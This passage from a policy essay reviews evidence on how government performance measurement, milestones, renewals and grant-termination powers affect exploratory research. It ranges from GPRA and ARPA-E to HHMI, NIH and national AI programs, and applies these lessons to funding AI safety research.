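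The Defense Department's basic research program, which cost about $1.3 billion in 2002, earned OMB's top rating, with a score of 80 out of 100 for results. OMB accepted that nobody could predict the results of any specific project, so it looked mainly at how the department chose and managed its portfolio. One measure was whether independent reviewers certified every two years that the portfolio was of high quality, useful to national security and well run. The long-term measure was the share of research that the department funded without a competition judged on scientific quality, known as merit review. The target was to cut this share from 6 percent to 3 percent in two years.

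This target is as countable as a benchmark score, but it doesn't require researchers to predict a discovery or stick to a plan. It mainly put pressure on Congress, by giving the department a number to cite against earmarks, the funds that legislators direct to particular projects. OMB had found that earmarks had grown over the previous decade and contributed less to the department's mission than its typical project did.

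A department could meet a process measure perfectly while its reviewers chose dull or mistaken projects. The measure is still a counterexample to the idea that a budget office will always insist on countable discoveries. A government could set similar targets for exploratory safety research, such as the independence of its reviewers or the share of money awarded in open competition.

The top rating did not bring the program more money. The administration planned $1,309 million for 2004, nearly 8 percent less than the estimated $1,417 million for 2003. Presidents' budgets usually leave out the earmarks that Congress adds, so part of the drop may reflect missing earmarks rather than cuts to work the department wanted.

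Research programs at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a harder time. PART required programs to show efficiency as well as results, and OMB wanted EPA's to relate their costs to outcomes, such as improvements in health or the environment. But a study of a pollutant improves health only if regulators act on it, companies comply and people's exposure then falls, which may take decades. Dividing the eventual benefit by one year's research budget gives a number that depends mostly on what other people did.

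EPA asked the Academies to settle the matter. *Evaluating Research Efficiency in the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2008) concluded that efficiency measures based on ultimate outcomes were neither achievable nor valid for research. It also separated two questions that OMB's requirement had combined. It left expert panels to judge investment efficiency, meaning whether the agency was funding the right research and doing it well. It accepted quantitative measures for process efficiency, such as how quickly and cheaply the agency reviewed proposals or completed planned steps.

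The EPA case is more like AI safety than the Defense case, because much safety research also prevents harm only if someone else acts on it. An efficiency ratio would favor whichever team could claim the most immediate outcome. A test suite that developers adopt within a year would probably look more efficient than a theory that improves ten later test suites, even if the theory did more good.

### Counting backward

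The Academies advised judging basic research in retrospect but did not specify how to count its results. Two American studies in the 1960s attempted such a count and reached opposite conclusions.

The Defense Department's Project Hindsight, which reported its first results in 1966, examined 20 weapon systems, among them the Minuteman missile and the C-141 transport aircraft. Teams of scientists and engineers worked backward from each system and listed the "events" (distinct advances in science or technology) that made it better than its predecessor. NSF then paid for a study published in 1968, Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES), which worked backward from five civilian innovations, including the video recorder, the electron microscope and the contraceptive pill.

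| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Defense Department | NSF |
| Starting point | 20 weapon systems | 5 civilian innovations |
| Events traced | About 700 | About 340 |
| How far back | About 20 years | 50 years or more |
| Events from research without a practical mission | 0.3 percent | About 70 percent |

Hindsight classed 91 percent of its events as technology and 9 percent as science. Almost all of the science was motivated by a military or commercial need, and only about two events came from undirected research. A reader of Hindsight could reasonably conclude that the Pentagon was wasting its money on basic science, while a reader of TRACES could conclude that most innovation depended on it.

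The time windows explain much of the difference. In TRACES, research without a mission was most common between 20 and 30 years before the innovation. A study that stopped at 20 years would have missed that peak and counted mainly the engineering that followed. Hindsight also counted only what separated a new weapon from an older one, so it left out knowledge that both relied on, such as Newton's mechanics or Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, however essential.

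Hindsight classified science by whether a sponsor had a need in mind, so fundamental work that the military had funded for a purpose counted as directed. Pasteur's research and exploratory safety research would have counted as directed too. Hindsight's 0.3 percent figure for undirected science is therefore a poor guide to the value of seeking fundamental understanding.

TRACES covered only five innovations, and a study with no firm starting date can nearly always find an earlier scientific paper to include. Neither TRACES nor Hindsight counted the basic research that led nowhere, so neither could estimate the return on an average dollar. Each study also reached a conclusion that suited its sponsor's budget. Interpretability is harder still to study this way, because most research on the insides of modern neural networks is less than 20 years old, and even Hindsight looked back that far.

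In late 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation." Project Hindsight had given evidence to people who doubted the value of undirected science, but it was probably not the main cause of the amendment. Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, wanted civilian agencies to take over civilian science, and many people were uneasy about military money in universities during the Vietnam War.

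The amendment's effect is hard to isolate. The department reviewed its projects and found that only a small part of the portfolio failed the amendment's test, and a year later Congress relaxed the wording to require only a potential relationship to a military function. Defense support for basic research did shrink in real terms over this period, but the decline had begun in the mid-1960s, before the amendment. Histories of computing often give the amendment a larger role than these facts suggest. They say that DARPA's managers had once let AI laboratories follow their own interests but in the 1970s asked them for military applications. If that account is right, the lasting effect came more from proposals that managers stopped encouraging, which a list of cancelled projects would not show, than from the cancellations themselves.

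### Whether performance data change budgets

Annual performance targets matter less if nobody uses the resulting data. Jerry Ellig, an economist at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, reviewed earlier research and found that several scholars thought GPRA had mostly influenced agency managers, with little effect on Congress or the president. Studies of American states and other countries had also found that managers used performance information but legislators' budget decisions hardly changed.

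In *Has GPRA Increased the Availability and Use of Performance Information?*, Ellig (2009) used surveys from 2000 and 2007 that asked managers at the main federal agencies how much they used performance data. He compared their answers with the Mercatus Center's scores for each agency's GPRA reports. Managers at agencies with better reports said they used the data more. When one agency's score was 10 points higher than another's, about 6.5 percentage points more of its managers said they used performance information to allocate resources, other things being equal. This is a correlation, and it may arise because well-run agencies both write better reports and use more data. The scores also came from Ellig's own research center.

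His results for research agencies are more surprising. The table compares an agency that spends its whole budget on research and development with one that spends everything on providing services directly, holding the other factors in his model constant.

| Managers who say they ... | Average across agencies | Difference for an all-research agency |
|---|---|---|
| Have measures of output | 57% | 14 points lower |
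| Use performance data to set priorities | 50% | 22 points lower |
| Use them to set job expectations | 49% | 18 points lower |
| Use them to allocate resources | 49% | No clear difference |

Ellig describes the effects of program type as small, but he calculated them for the average agency, which spent only 9 percent of its budget on research. The effects are large for an agency like NSF. So the managers with the least suitable measures were also the least likely to set priorities by them. This is sensible, and the opposite of what we would expect from a strong legibility bias. The last row is less reassuring, since research-heavy agencies were apparently about as likely as others to use the data to allocate money. One or two unusual agencies could have produced either result, because the estimates come from only 46 observations and very few of the agencies do mainly research.

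Later studies of PART point in a similar direction. John Gilmour and David Lewis (2006) found that programs with better scores tended to fare somewhat better in the president's 2004 budget proposal, although politics also mattered. Congress still had to decide the appropriations. Donald Moynihan and Stéphane Lavertu (2012) found that managers who took part in the GPRA and PART routines were more likely to use the data to refine their goals and measures, but not to make most other decisions.

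The largest shift in research funding in these years also went against the predicted bias. In 1998 the National Institutes of Health received about half of all federal spending on basic research, according to the National Academies. Congress doubled the institutes' budget between 1998 and 2003, as agencies were implementing GPRA. Voters care about curing diseases, and legislators knew this without performance reports. A government worried about losing control of its AI systems might fund alignment research on the same basis, regardless of annual targets.

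If budgets seldom respond to performance scores, a legibility bias has to work mostly through managers' expectations of how reviewers will react. A manager who expects questions about a vague budget line drops it before OMB sees it, or asks the researchers for something easier to explain. Congress then has no weak result to penalize, and a study comparing scores with appropriations finds no effect. The workshop participants who worried about long-term research described this kind of pressure, but their testimony doesn't show how often managers gave in to it. A better test would compare the ideas managers considered with the ones they put forward, but agencies rarely keep or publish the records needed to do that.

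### Benchmarks and the power to stop a grant

The Obama administration dropped PART, and in 2010 Congress revised GPRA. The revised law tied strategic plans to presidential terms and required the larger agencies to choose a few priority goals that they could achieve in about two years. Senior officials had to review progress on those goals every quarter. Agencies could still use the alternative form to describe success in words. But they now had even more reason to choose priority goals that would show progress within months.

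An executive order of August 2025 moved the pressure to show measurable progress from agency reports to individual grants. The order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (Federal Register, 2025), criticizes "too much unfocused research of marginal social utility" and says that discretionary awards should include "clear benchmarks for measuring success and progress towards relevant goals." "Benchmarks" here means measures of any kind, not specifically tests of AI systems.

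The order directs agencies to give research grants to a mix of recipients, some likely to produce "immediately demonstrable results" and others with the potential for longer-term breakthroughs. It doesn't specify what a benchmark has to measure. An interpretability team could promise to test two named explanations of a model's behavior within a year and publish the outcome either way. That would be a clear benchmark, and the team could meet it without making any particular discovery.

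The order makes senior appointees, most of whom owe their posts to the president, responsible for judging progress. They must review grants before the agency issues them and again every year, when they check for "substantial progress" and consistency with the agency's priorities. At least one subject-matter expert must review each scientific proposal, but expert recommendations remain advisory, and the order forbids appointees to defer to them routinely. This is nearly the opposite of what the Academies advised. The annual review must also include a way to hold officials accountable for the grants they selected, so a program officer who backs a speculative project now risks being held personally accountable if an appointee sees no progress.

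The order also told agencies to write grant terms that let them end a grant at any time, including when it no longer serves agency priorities. In May 2026 OMB proposed a rule that would turn much of this into binding regulation. Bradner, Crossan and colleagues (2026), in *OMB Rule Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Financial Assistance Requirements*, explain that an agency could end a grant on these grounds without offering an appeal, even if the researchers had met every condition. Expert review would again be advisory. The rule would also encourage agencies to make multiyear awards where these suit the program. That would help exploratory work on its own, but a multiyear award gives researchers less security if the agency can end it at will.

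Under the same proposal, agencies would have to label each scientific research award as basic, applied or experimental development, and researchers would repeat the label in their performance reports (Federal Register, 2026). A reviewer who saw the "basic" label might apply gentler standards, as the Academies wanted, but the label could equally make it easy to find the projects with the fewest results. Exploratory safety research, like Pasteur's work, fits none of the labels well. Researchers would also have to justify each request for payment, which OMB says would help tie funds to "measurable award activities and outcomes."

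OMB had reviewed almost 165,000 public comments on the proposal by early September, when the House passed the stopgap bill by 370 votes to 48. The bill blocks the rule, and any substantially similar one, through December 11, 2026. Zhang says it is unclear whether the block covers a separate NSF proposal with similar terms for ending grants. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026), an advocacy paper, argues that even without the rule, the administration is already cancelling grants and delaying them through political review. Most of the opposition concerns political control, and an appointee who cancels a grant because they dislike its subject is not showing a legibility bias. But the same powers would let an appointee end an exploratory project because its first year produced nothing easy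 to report, even if Congress never looked at a performance target.

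## Milestones, renewals and how tightly funders hold researchers

How the power to end a grant affects exploratory work depends on how often a funder reviews the work and how it responds to disappointing results. Some public agencies review projects every three months and often change the plan. Others leave researchers alone for several years and then decide whether to renew their funding. Economists have studied several such arrangements in medicine, energy, defense and public works.

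### How a milestone-managed project runs

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E) funds high-risk energy technology for the US Energy Department. Congress modeled it on DARPA, and it manages its projects more closely than most public funders do. It hires specialists as program directors for about three years, and each designs a program around a technical problem. For one program in 2010, the agency sought electric-car batteries that would cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when lithium-ion systems typically cost $800 to $1,200. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, report that the agency chose 9 of the 74 full proposals.

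The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) describes what happens after a team wins:

1. The team and the program manager negotiate a budget, an end date and a list of technical milestones. The average award is $2.3 million, and most projects last two or three years.
2. Every quarter, the team reports its progress and meets the manager, who rates the project green, yellow or red. Green means that the team is meeting its milestones. Yellow means that it has missed some but can recover. Red means that it has missed a "go/no-go" milestone, one important enough to put the whole project in doubt.
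3. The manager lets the project continue as planned, changes its milestones, budget or end date, or recommends ending it.

When a team misses a milestone, the manager tries to find out why and what the team learned. If the target was too ambitious, the manager may lower, postpone or drop it. If the team meets every target easily, the manager may make later ones harder. At least 45 percent of projects gained or lost a milestone. The share whose milestones changed in any way is probably higher, because the agency's database often missed edits to existing milestones.

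ARPA-E managers rated 55 percent of project quarters green, 38 percent yellow and 7 percent red. These ratings are more informative than the Defense Department's, which were 96 percent green. About a third of projects with a red rating improved by the next quarter, and some had several red quarters in a row and still ran to the end. ARPA-E ended 25 projects early, 22 of which were rated red in their last quarter. Those 25 are 6 percent of completed projects if the total is 440, or 11 percent if it is 234. The Academies give both totals.

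### What a go/no-go review is worth

Ending projects early can make risky research affordable, even though it seems likely to discourage it. Suppose a project has a 20 percent chance of working and would be worth $20 million to the funder if it did. It costs $1 million in the first year and $4 million after that. A funder that had to commit all $5 million at the start would lose $1 million on average, because the expected return is only $4 million. If a review after the first year could perfectly separate good ideas from hopeless ones, the funder would pay the remaining $4 million only one time in five and would gain $2.2 million on average.

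Real reviews are sometimes wrong, so in the last three rows of this table, half of the good ideas miss the first-year milestone, along with all of the hopeless ones.

| What happens after the first year | Average result for the funder |
|---|---|
| No review, and every project continues | Loses $1.0 million |
| The review identifies every good idea | Gains $2.2 million |
| The funder stops every project that missed the milestone | Gains $0.6 million |
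| The manager recognizes half of the good ideas that missed, and keeps them | Gains $1.4 million |
| The manager keeps those, but also keeps a quarter of the hopeless ideas | Gains $0.6 million |

A manager with discretion is therefore valuable only if they can tell an unlucky project from a bad one. In the last row, being slightly too lenient with hopeless ideas cancels the whole benefit of rescuing good ones.

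The accuracy of the milestone matters just as much. With these numbers and a strict rule, the funder should not start the project if more than about 69 percent of good ideas would miss the milestone. Exploratory safety research may often be in this position, since even good interpretability work may have no definite results after a year. A team planning a larger training run is more likely to hit its first-year target if its approach is sound. A funder that applied the same strict rule to both teams would end a larger share of the good safety projects, even if it valued the two kinds of work equally.

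### Promising a result or promising a test

Some of this error comes from how people write milestones. Suppose a team is building a tool to detect faults that others have planted in AI models. One milestone could be that the tool finds 80 percent of the faults by month 12. Another could be that, by month 12, the team has run the tool on all the models and reported how many faults it found.

The first milestone commits the team to a result, and if the team misses it, the manager doesn't know whether the idea was wrong, the target was too high or the team worked badly. The second commits the team to running a test, which a competent team can almost always do. Missing it therefore suggests poor work or poor planning, and the manager can learn something about the idea from the number of faults found. A team that expects its funder to judge it this way has less reason to choose a method it already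 knows will work, which is the choice early termination encourages in Manso's model.

A project built around tests can still have a go/no-go review. The manager and the team might agree in advance to stop if the tool finds fewer than a fifth of the faults. If the team ran the test well and the tool found only a tenth, the project would end, but the team would have done its job and could apply for money to try something else.

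Tests are harder for an administrator to use, though. Someone has to judge whether the test was demanding enough, because a team could protect itself by choosing one with no risk of an embarrassing result. The outcome may also look bad in an annual report, where "found 10 percent, so we stopped" takes more explaining than "found 80 percent, as promised." Some exploratory teams can't name even the test a year ahead, because they don't yet know which explanation they will want to check. They could promise next quarter's tests and leave the rest of the plan open, but only if the funder meets them every quarter.

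### Longer terms for individual scientists

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, does without most of these controls. In the 1990s, it appointed biomedical scientists for five years at a time, let them change their research as they liked and usually renewed their appointments at least once. It funded scientists it dropped for about two more years while they looked for other support. A standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for a specific project, usually for three to five years, and the scientist has to compete for funding again at the end.

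Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards and typically depended on NIH grants. They weighted the comparison group to resemble the HHMI group and tracked how each group's output changed over time. They estimated that an HHMI appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent and the number of those papers that ranked in the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. The HHMI scientists also moved further into topics new to them.

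Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso also found that HHMI scientists published 35 percent more papers that did worse than any of their own earlier papers. This is some evidence that they took more risks, but the similar percentage rise in their total output weakens it, since these failures made up roughly the same share of their work as before. The increase in highly cited papers is harder to explain by volume alone.

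The study cannot isolate the effect of patience. HHMI also gives its scientists more money, more prestige and feedback from excellent colleagues, and any of these could produce better papers. HHMI's selectors may also have spotted promise that didn't show up in the records the economists used for matching. The results are good evidence for HHMI's whole package, at least when a funder gives it to scientists who already have a strong record. They don't show how well a government program would work if it copied the five-year term and the freedom to change topics but left out the extra money.

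The terms also depend on trust. Azoulay told MIT News that researchers have to believe nobody will punish them for short-term failure. HHMI can support that belief with its record of renewals and large endowment. Researchers have less reason to trust a five-year promise from an agency whose budget Congress sets every year.

### Renewals at the NIH

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined NIH renewal decisions. They followed 103,164 cycles of the agency's standard research grants, held by 37,222 scientists between 1980 and 2015. About 45 percent of the cycles led to a renewal.

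They could not read the renewal proposals, so they used the papers from the previous cycle to estimate how risky each line of research was. They compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth on each of four measures of risk. They adjusted for the scientist's age, record and institution, the field, the year and other factors.

| Sign of risk in the papers | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth compared with the safest tenth |
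|---|---|
| A wide gap between the most-cited and least-cited papers | 9.5 percentage points lower |
| A paper that later researchers cited without citing the work it built on | 11.1 percentage points lower |
| A shift away from the scientist's own earlier topics | 6.9 percentage points lower |
| Combinations of topics that no other funded scientist in the area was studying | 4.0 percentage points lower |

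The penalty in the third row was about as large for scientists whose original proposal had already departed from their earlier work. Reviewers had approved that change of direction, so the penalty probably doesn't just reflect annoyance with scientists who spent their grant on something else.

All four measures have weaknesses. A wide gap in citations could mean that a scientist took risks or that one of the papers was bad. The data also leave out grants that produced no papers, which probably include many of the riskiest. Azoulay and Greenblatt couldn't distinguish scientists whose renewal applications were rejected from those who never applied, though they think most applied. They describe their results as correlations and do not claim that risk-taking caused the lower renewal rates.

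Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that the penalty for risk was too large, although some penalty could be the right policy because scientists may be overconfident about their own ideas. Sensible reviewers would be most tolerant of risk when little is known yet about a project's value, as with new investigators and new fields. On most of the measures, the penalty was larger in those cases. Among renewed grants, the riskier ones also tended to produce papers that later patents cited more, which suggests that reviewers had held them to a higher standard. This result reversed for the citation-gap measure once Azoulay and Greenblatt adjusted for how productive the earlier cycle had been.

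These findings complicate the case for expert review that the National Academies made in response to GPRA. The NIH already relies on specialists, so the penalty can't come only from distant administrators who need a numerical measure of results. Specialists may dislike uncertain work themselves, or they may think the agency needs steady successes to show Congress. The panel format could also matter, because a project that one reviewer loves and another distrusts gets a mediocre average score.

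But under the specialists' review, research that used recent combinations of topics was more likely to win renewal, by about as much as risky research was less likely to. This kind of review might help an alignment researcher with a fashionable new method and hurt one who abandoned a productive method to try something nobody else was funded to study.

### Managers who can overrule reviewers and rewrite the plan

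ARPA-E's program managers see reviewers' scores but don't have to follow them. Goldstein and Kearney studied how the managers used this freedom, drawing on the agency's internal records of 1,216 full proposals to targeted programs between 2009 and 2015 and 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015.

A proposal with an average score one point higher on the five-point scale was about 19 percentage points more likely to win funding. If managers had funded proposals strictly in order of average score, the difference would have been about 47 points. Of the 165 finished projects, 55 percent would not have been funded under such a ranking. That share would have been about 69 percent if managers had chosen proposals at random, so they used the scores but often overruled them.

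When managers overruled reviewers, they mostly did so in favor of proposals that had a champion among the reviewers. A high score from one reviewer raised a proposal's chances, while a low score from another made little difference once Goldstein and Kearney took the high score into account. Among proposals with the same average score, managers also preferred those on which reviewers disagreed, although this result was no longer statistically significant when Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews. This way of choosing is close to the opposite of how a panel that looks for consensus would choose.

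The projects with low scores did about as well as the others on early measures of success. Across the whole group, 45 percent of projects led to a paper, 42 percent to a patent application and 32 percent to some sign of market interest, such as private investment or a new company. So the managers' choices made no visible difference, good or bad, to these short-run results. But the point of backing a controversial project is the small chance of a very large success, and a sample of 165 young projects is too small to show that. The managers also supervised the projects they had picked, and may have given their favorites more help.

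In an earlier paper, *Know when to fold 'em* (2020), Goldstein and Kearney studied how managers handled projects already under way. Managers often changed projects, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce papers, patents or other early outputs than projects that ended up at a similar size without a cut. This suggests that managers could recognize weak projects, although cutting a project midway can also harm it.

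But most changes were not cuts. On average, managers added $0.2 million to a project's budget and half a year to its length. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) suggests that the agency could approve controversial projects partly because it could later end the ones that went badly. It also points out that researchers at ARPA-E have less freedom than HHMI scientists, and that the program manager does much of the exploring instead, by choosing the problem, picking the teams and changing the targets as evidence comes in.

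This makes ARPA-E an important exception to the idea that frequent checks suppress risky work. It is weaker evidence for milestones themselves, because every project in the data had a manager who could rewrite its milestones. Nobody has compared these projects with similar ones that had fixed milestones or none. All four economists also worked on the Academies' review of ARPA-E, two as committee members and two as consultants, so these sources are less independent of each other than they appear.

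DARPA's history offers a rough comparison. In the 1960s and 1990s, its managers issued broad calls for ideas and funded the people they thought were right for the work. Under Tony Tether, its director from 2001 to 2008, the agency relied more on go/no-go milestones and ended projects that missed them. During his tenure, its funding for academic researchers fell by half, while its total budget stayed about the same. Tether was also moving DARPA closer to military applications, so the stricter reviews may have been more a result of that shift than a separate cause of the decline.

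The long-term results are mixed even at ARPA-E. Researchers compared 25 startups funded by the agency with similar companies and found that the ARPA-E startups patented more inventions, according to UMass Amherst, but were no better at surviving, raising venture capital or finding a buyer.

### Letting researchers name the problem

A funder also exercises control before a project begins, through the wording of its call for proposals. The US Air Force has traditionally told small companies exactly what it wants. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* cites a call to "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials." In 2018, alongside these specified competitions, the Air Force began running open ones, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force could use. According to the Cato Institute's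 account of the reform, officials hoped to reach new kinds of companies and find ideas that the Air Force did not yet know it needed.

*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of competition using administrative records from 2003 to 2019. Winners and losers usually differ in quality, so simply comparing them would exaggerate the benefit of an award. Howell and colleagues instead compared companies that scored just above a competition's funding cutoff with companies that scored just below it. These companies should be nearly identical apart from the award.

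Winning an open competition made companies more likely to get later defense contracts outside the small-business program, to raise venture capital and to file patents. Winning a specified competition had no positive effect on new technology, but it made companies more likely to win further awards from the same program, which Howell and colleagues call lock-in. Open competitions attracted younger and less established companies, but Howell and colleagues present evidence that this did not account for the whole difference in outcomes.

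This study has the strongest research design of those described here, because whether a company near the cutoff won an award was close to random. It shows how each kind of award affected those companies, but it is less decisive about why the effects differed, since companies chose which competitions to enter. The open competitions let companies choose the problem, but the Air Force still expected them to propose something useful to it. The outcomes were all countable and appeared within a few years. A government could open its AI safety calls in the same way and still receive mostly proposals for test suites and monitoring products, since companies can sell those.

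A specified call can also draw scientists into a subject, an advantage that the Air Force study did not measure. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* compares the publications of scientists who won federal energy grants with those of similar scientists who did not. The winners' later research moved closer to the grant's topic. The shift was largest at ARPA-E, which deliberately recruits scientists from other fields, and smaller for the National Science Foundation's general calls. A government that wants more people working on alignment may therefore attract more of them by naming the subject, as long as it does not prescribe the methods or results.

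### Autonomy and monitoring in Nigeria

Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger tested a broader version of the question outside research, in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (2018). They used independent engineers' assessments of more than 4,700 public works projects in Nigeria, such as roads, dams and boreholes. They also interviewed senior managers at the 63 civil service organizations responsible for the projects, and scored each organization on how much autonomy it gave staff and how heavily it relied on incentives and monitoring.

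Organizations that scored one standard deviation higher on autonomy had an 18 percent higher completion rate, while those that scored one standard deviation higher on incentives and monitoring had a 14 percent lower one. These differences matter because officials in the country studied never started 38 percent of the projects.

A government might monitor an organization more closely because it is failing, which could explain the association with monitoring. Rasul and Rogger adjusted for the type and complexity of projects and for other features of the organizations, but they did not assign management practices at random. Nigeria's civil service also had weak incentives and problems with corruption, so its monitoring may have worked worse than a research agency's would.

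A borehole is also about as easy to check as anything a government pays for. If monitoring goes with worse results even for boreholes, its harm isn't limited to work that outsiders can't see, and the Nigerian results give no particular reason to expect a tilt from exploratory research toward training runs. A later study of Ghana's civil service by Rasul, Rogger and Martin Williams, *Management, Organizational Performance, and Task Clarity* (2021), is more relevant. It covered more than 3,600 tasks in 45 organizations and found the same overall pattern as in Nigeria. But when officials could define a task clearly in advance, more incentives and monitoring went with a higher completion rate. This would favor tight management for a training run or a test suite and loose management for open-ended research, as the multitask model also suggests.

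### The Node 2 deadline

The cases so far concern whether researchers finish useful work. A widely known deadline may also influence how people judge danger. In its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board described such a deadline at NASA, the US space agency.

By 2001, the International Space Station was far over budget, and the White House and Congress had put NASA on a kind of probation. To regain their confidence, NASA had to complete the core of the American part of the station on time. The last piece was a connecting module called Node 2, which NASA planned to launch on February 19, 2004. Managers received a screensaver that counted down the seconds to that date. The schedule had no slack. It called for four shuttle flights in the last five months, which would have required about as much preparation work as NASA had faced just before the loss of the shuttle Challenger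 in 1986.

In October 2002, a piece of insulating foam broke off a shuttle's fuel tank during launch and struck one of the boosters. Managers asked for an analysis rather than classifying the strike as an anomaly, which would have put pressure on them to resolve it before the next flight. The deadline for the analysis slipped until after the shuttle Columbia was scheduled to return from its next mission. On January 16, 2003, foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. Columbia broke up on its return on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

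The Board found that the Node 2 countdown may have begun to influence managers' decisions, including the one about the October foam strike. While Columbia was in orbit, managers worried about how the new strike might affect the launch schedule. They could measure a delay in days, while the engineers only suspected that the wing might be damaged. The Board observed that the engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, when normally someone would have had to prove that it was safe.

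The engineers did have one numerical estimate of the damage, from a computer model called Crater. It predicted that the foam could penetrate deeper than the thickness of the wing's protective tiles. But Crater's developers had calibrated it on much smaller pieces of debris, and the engineers thought it usually overestimated the damage, so they discounted the result. The estimate therefore had less influence than the date, which everyone accepted.

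The Board said only that the schedule may have mattered, and there were clearly other causes. Foam had come off the tank on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, including flights under less schedule pressure, so managers had already got used to it. The accident is also a single case, studied because it ended badly. NASA has met many other deadlines without an accident, and those deadlines may have kept its programs from drifting.

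Still, a state AI project could easily recreate the conditions. It might promise the legislature a new model by a certain date and make the same managers responsible for both meeting the date and deciding whether to release. A safety team that had seen odd behavior it couldn't explain would then have to argue for a delay of known length without being able to say how large the danger was. The pressure would come from the training team's milestone, not from milestones on the safety team's own research.

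### Using this evidence for AI safety research

None of these studies covers AI research, and they disagree less than they first appear to. HHMI gave freedom to scientists, ARPA-E gave it to program managers, and the Air Force's open competitions gave some of it to companies. In each case, someone close to the technical work could change direction without first persuading a more distant official. The evidence therefore supports giving discretion to people close to the work more clearly than it supports leaving researchers alone. It also gives some support to longer funding terms, mainly from HHMI, but HHMI's longer terms came with more money and prestige.

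ARPA-E's approach may be hard to transfer to exploratory safety research. *Funding Breakthrough Research* argues that the model needs a mission with quantifiable goals and ways to track progress toward them. A battery program has both, since a manager who relaxes a cost target from $250 to $300 knows exactly how much the team has given up. The paper's example of a poor fit is the BRAIN Initiative, an NIH program to understand the human brain, because nobody has a practical way to measure how well scientists understand it. Most interpretability research has the same problem with artificial networks. An ARPA-style program could suit a team testing a fault-finding tool, but a team still working out what kind of explanation to look for would probably do better with terms like HHMI's.

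An ARPA-style program also needs managers who know the field well enough to tell an unlucky project from a hopeless one, and AI companies compete for the same people. ARPA-E has at least shown that a program doesn't depend on keeping any one manager. About 70 percent of its projects changed managers at least once, and the Academies found no sign that this harmed the projects.

Officials can also rewrite projects for political reasons. In April 2026, the Energy Department told Congress that it had reviewed 2,271 projects and intended to keep or modify 1,951 of them. It had already asked some teams to "rescope" their work to fit the administration's priorities, according to *What Exactly Does "Rescoping" Mean?* by Boyea, Daly and colleagues, several of whom are former department officials. They say that rescoping might mean removing references to diversity or dropping work on solar power. The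 list of projects to keep or modify includes ARPA-E awards, according to the Clean Air Task Force's *Continued uncertainty* (2026). A researcher who expects officials to change milestones for political reasons has a motive to propose safe and popular work, even if the program manager tolerates technical failure.

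## What government AI programs count as success

Several governments now pay for AI development directly and publish targets for it. Most of these targets concern computing power, model size or test scores, and safety results count little or not at all toward meeting them. Officials may have chosen such targets because outsiders can easily check them, or because their governments want capable AI.

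### Why capability work is easy to report

A capability project can give its sponsor a number at almost every stage. An auditor can count the chips when they arrive and later calculate the computing power used from their number, speed and running time. Before training starts, engineers choose the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. During training, software tracks the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. After training, testers can usually score the model on benchmarks within days, and a public leaderboard ranks it against other models worldwide.

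Chips, computing power and parameters describe what a project used, not what it achieved. But larger training runs have produced better AI models so often that a legislator can reasonably treat size as a sign of progress. Ahn and Seo (2026) report in the Korean article *LG, SKT and Upstage Clear the Second Hurdle* that SK Telecom's entry in South Korea's national AI contest grew from 519 billion parameters to 688 billion, and its average score on 14 benchmarks rose by 32.2 percentage points. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the extra size.

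Rankings also let a government compare itself with other countries, though nobody publishes a ranking of how well countries understand their models. Another Korean model, Motif 3, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. With that score, Korea's science ministry could announce that the model ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, as Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*.

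### One number for four years of progress

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, which came out in 2022. Pachocki (2026) proposed using this measure to compare AI developers and inform shared safety standards.

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that an evaluator calculates the loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

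*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40, and 47 percent for the right token.

The evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one. Few research programs of any kind could summarize four years' work so briefly for a budget committee.

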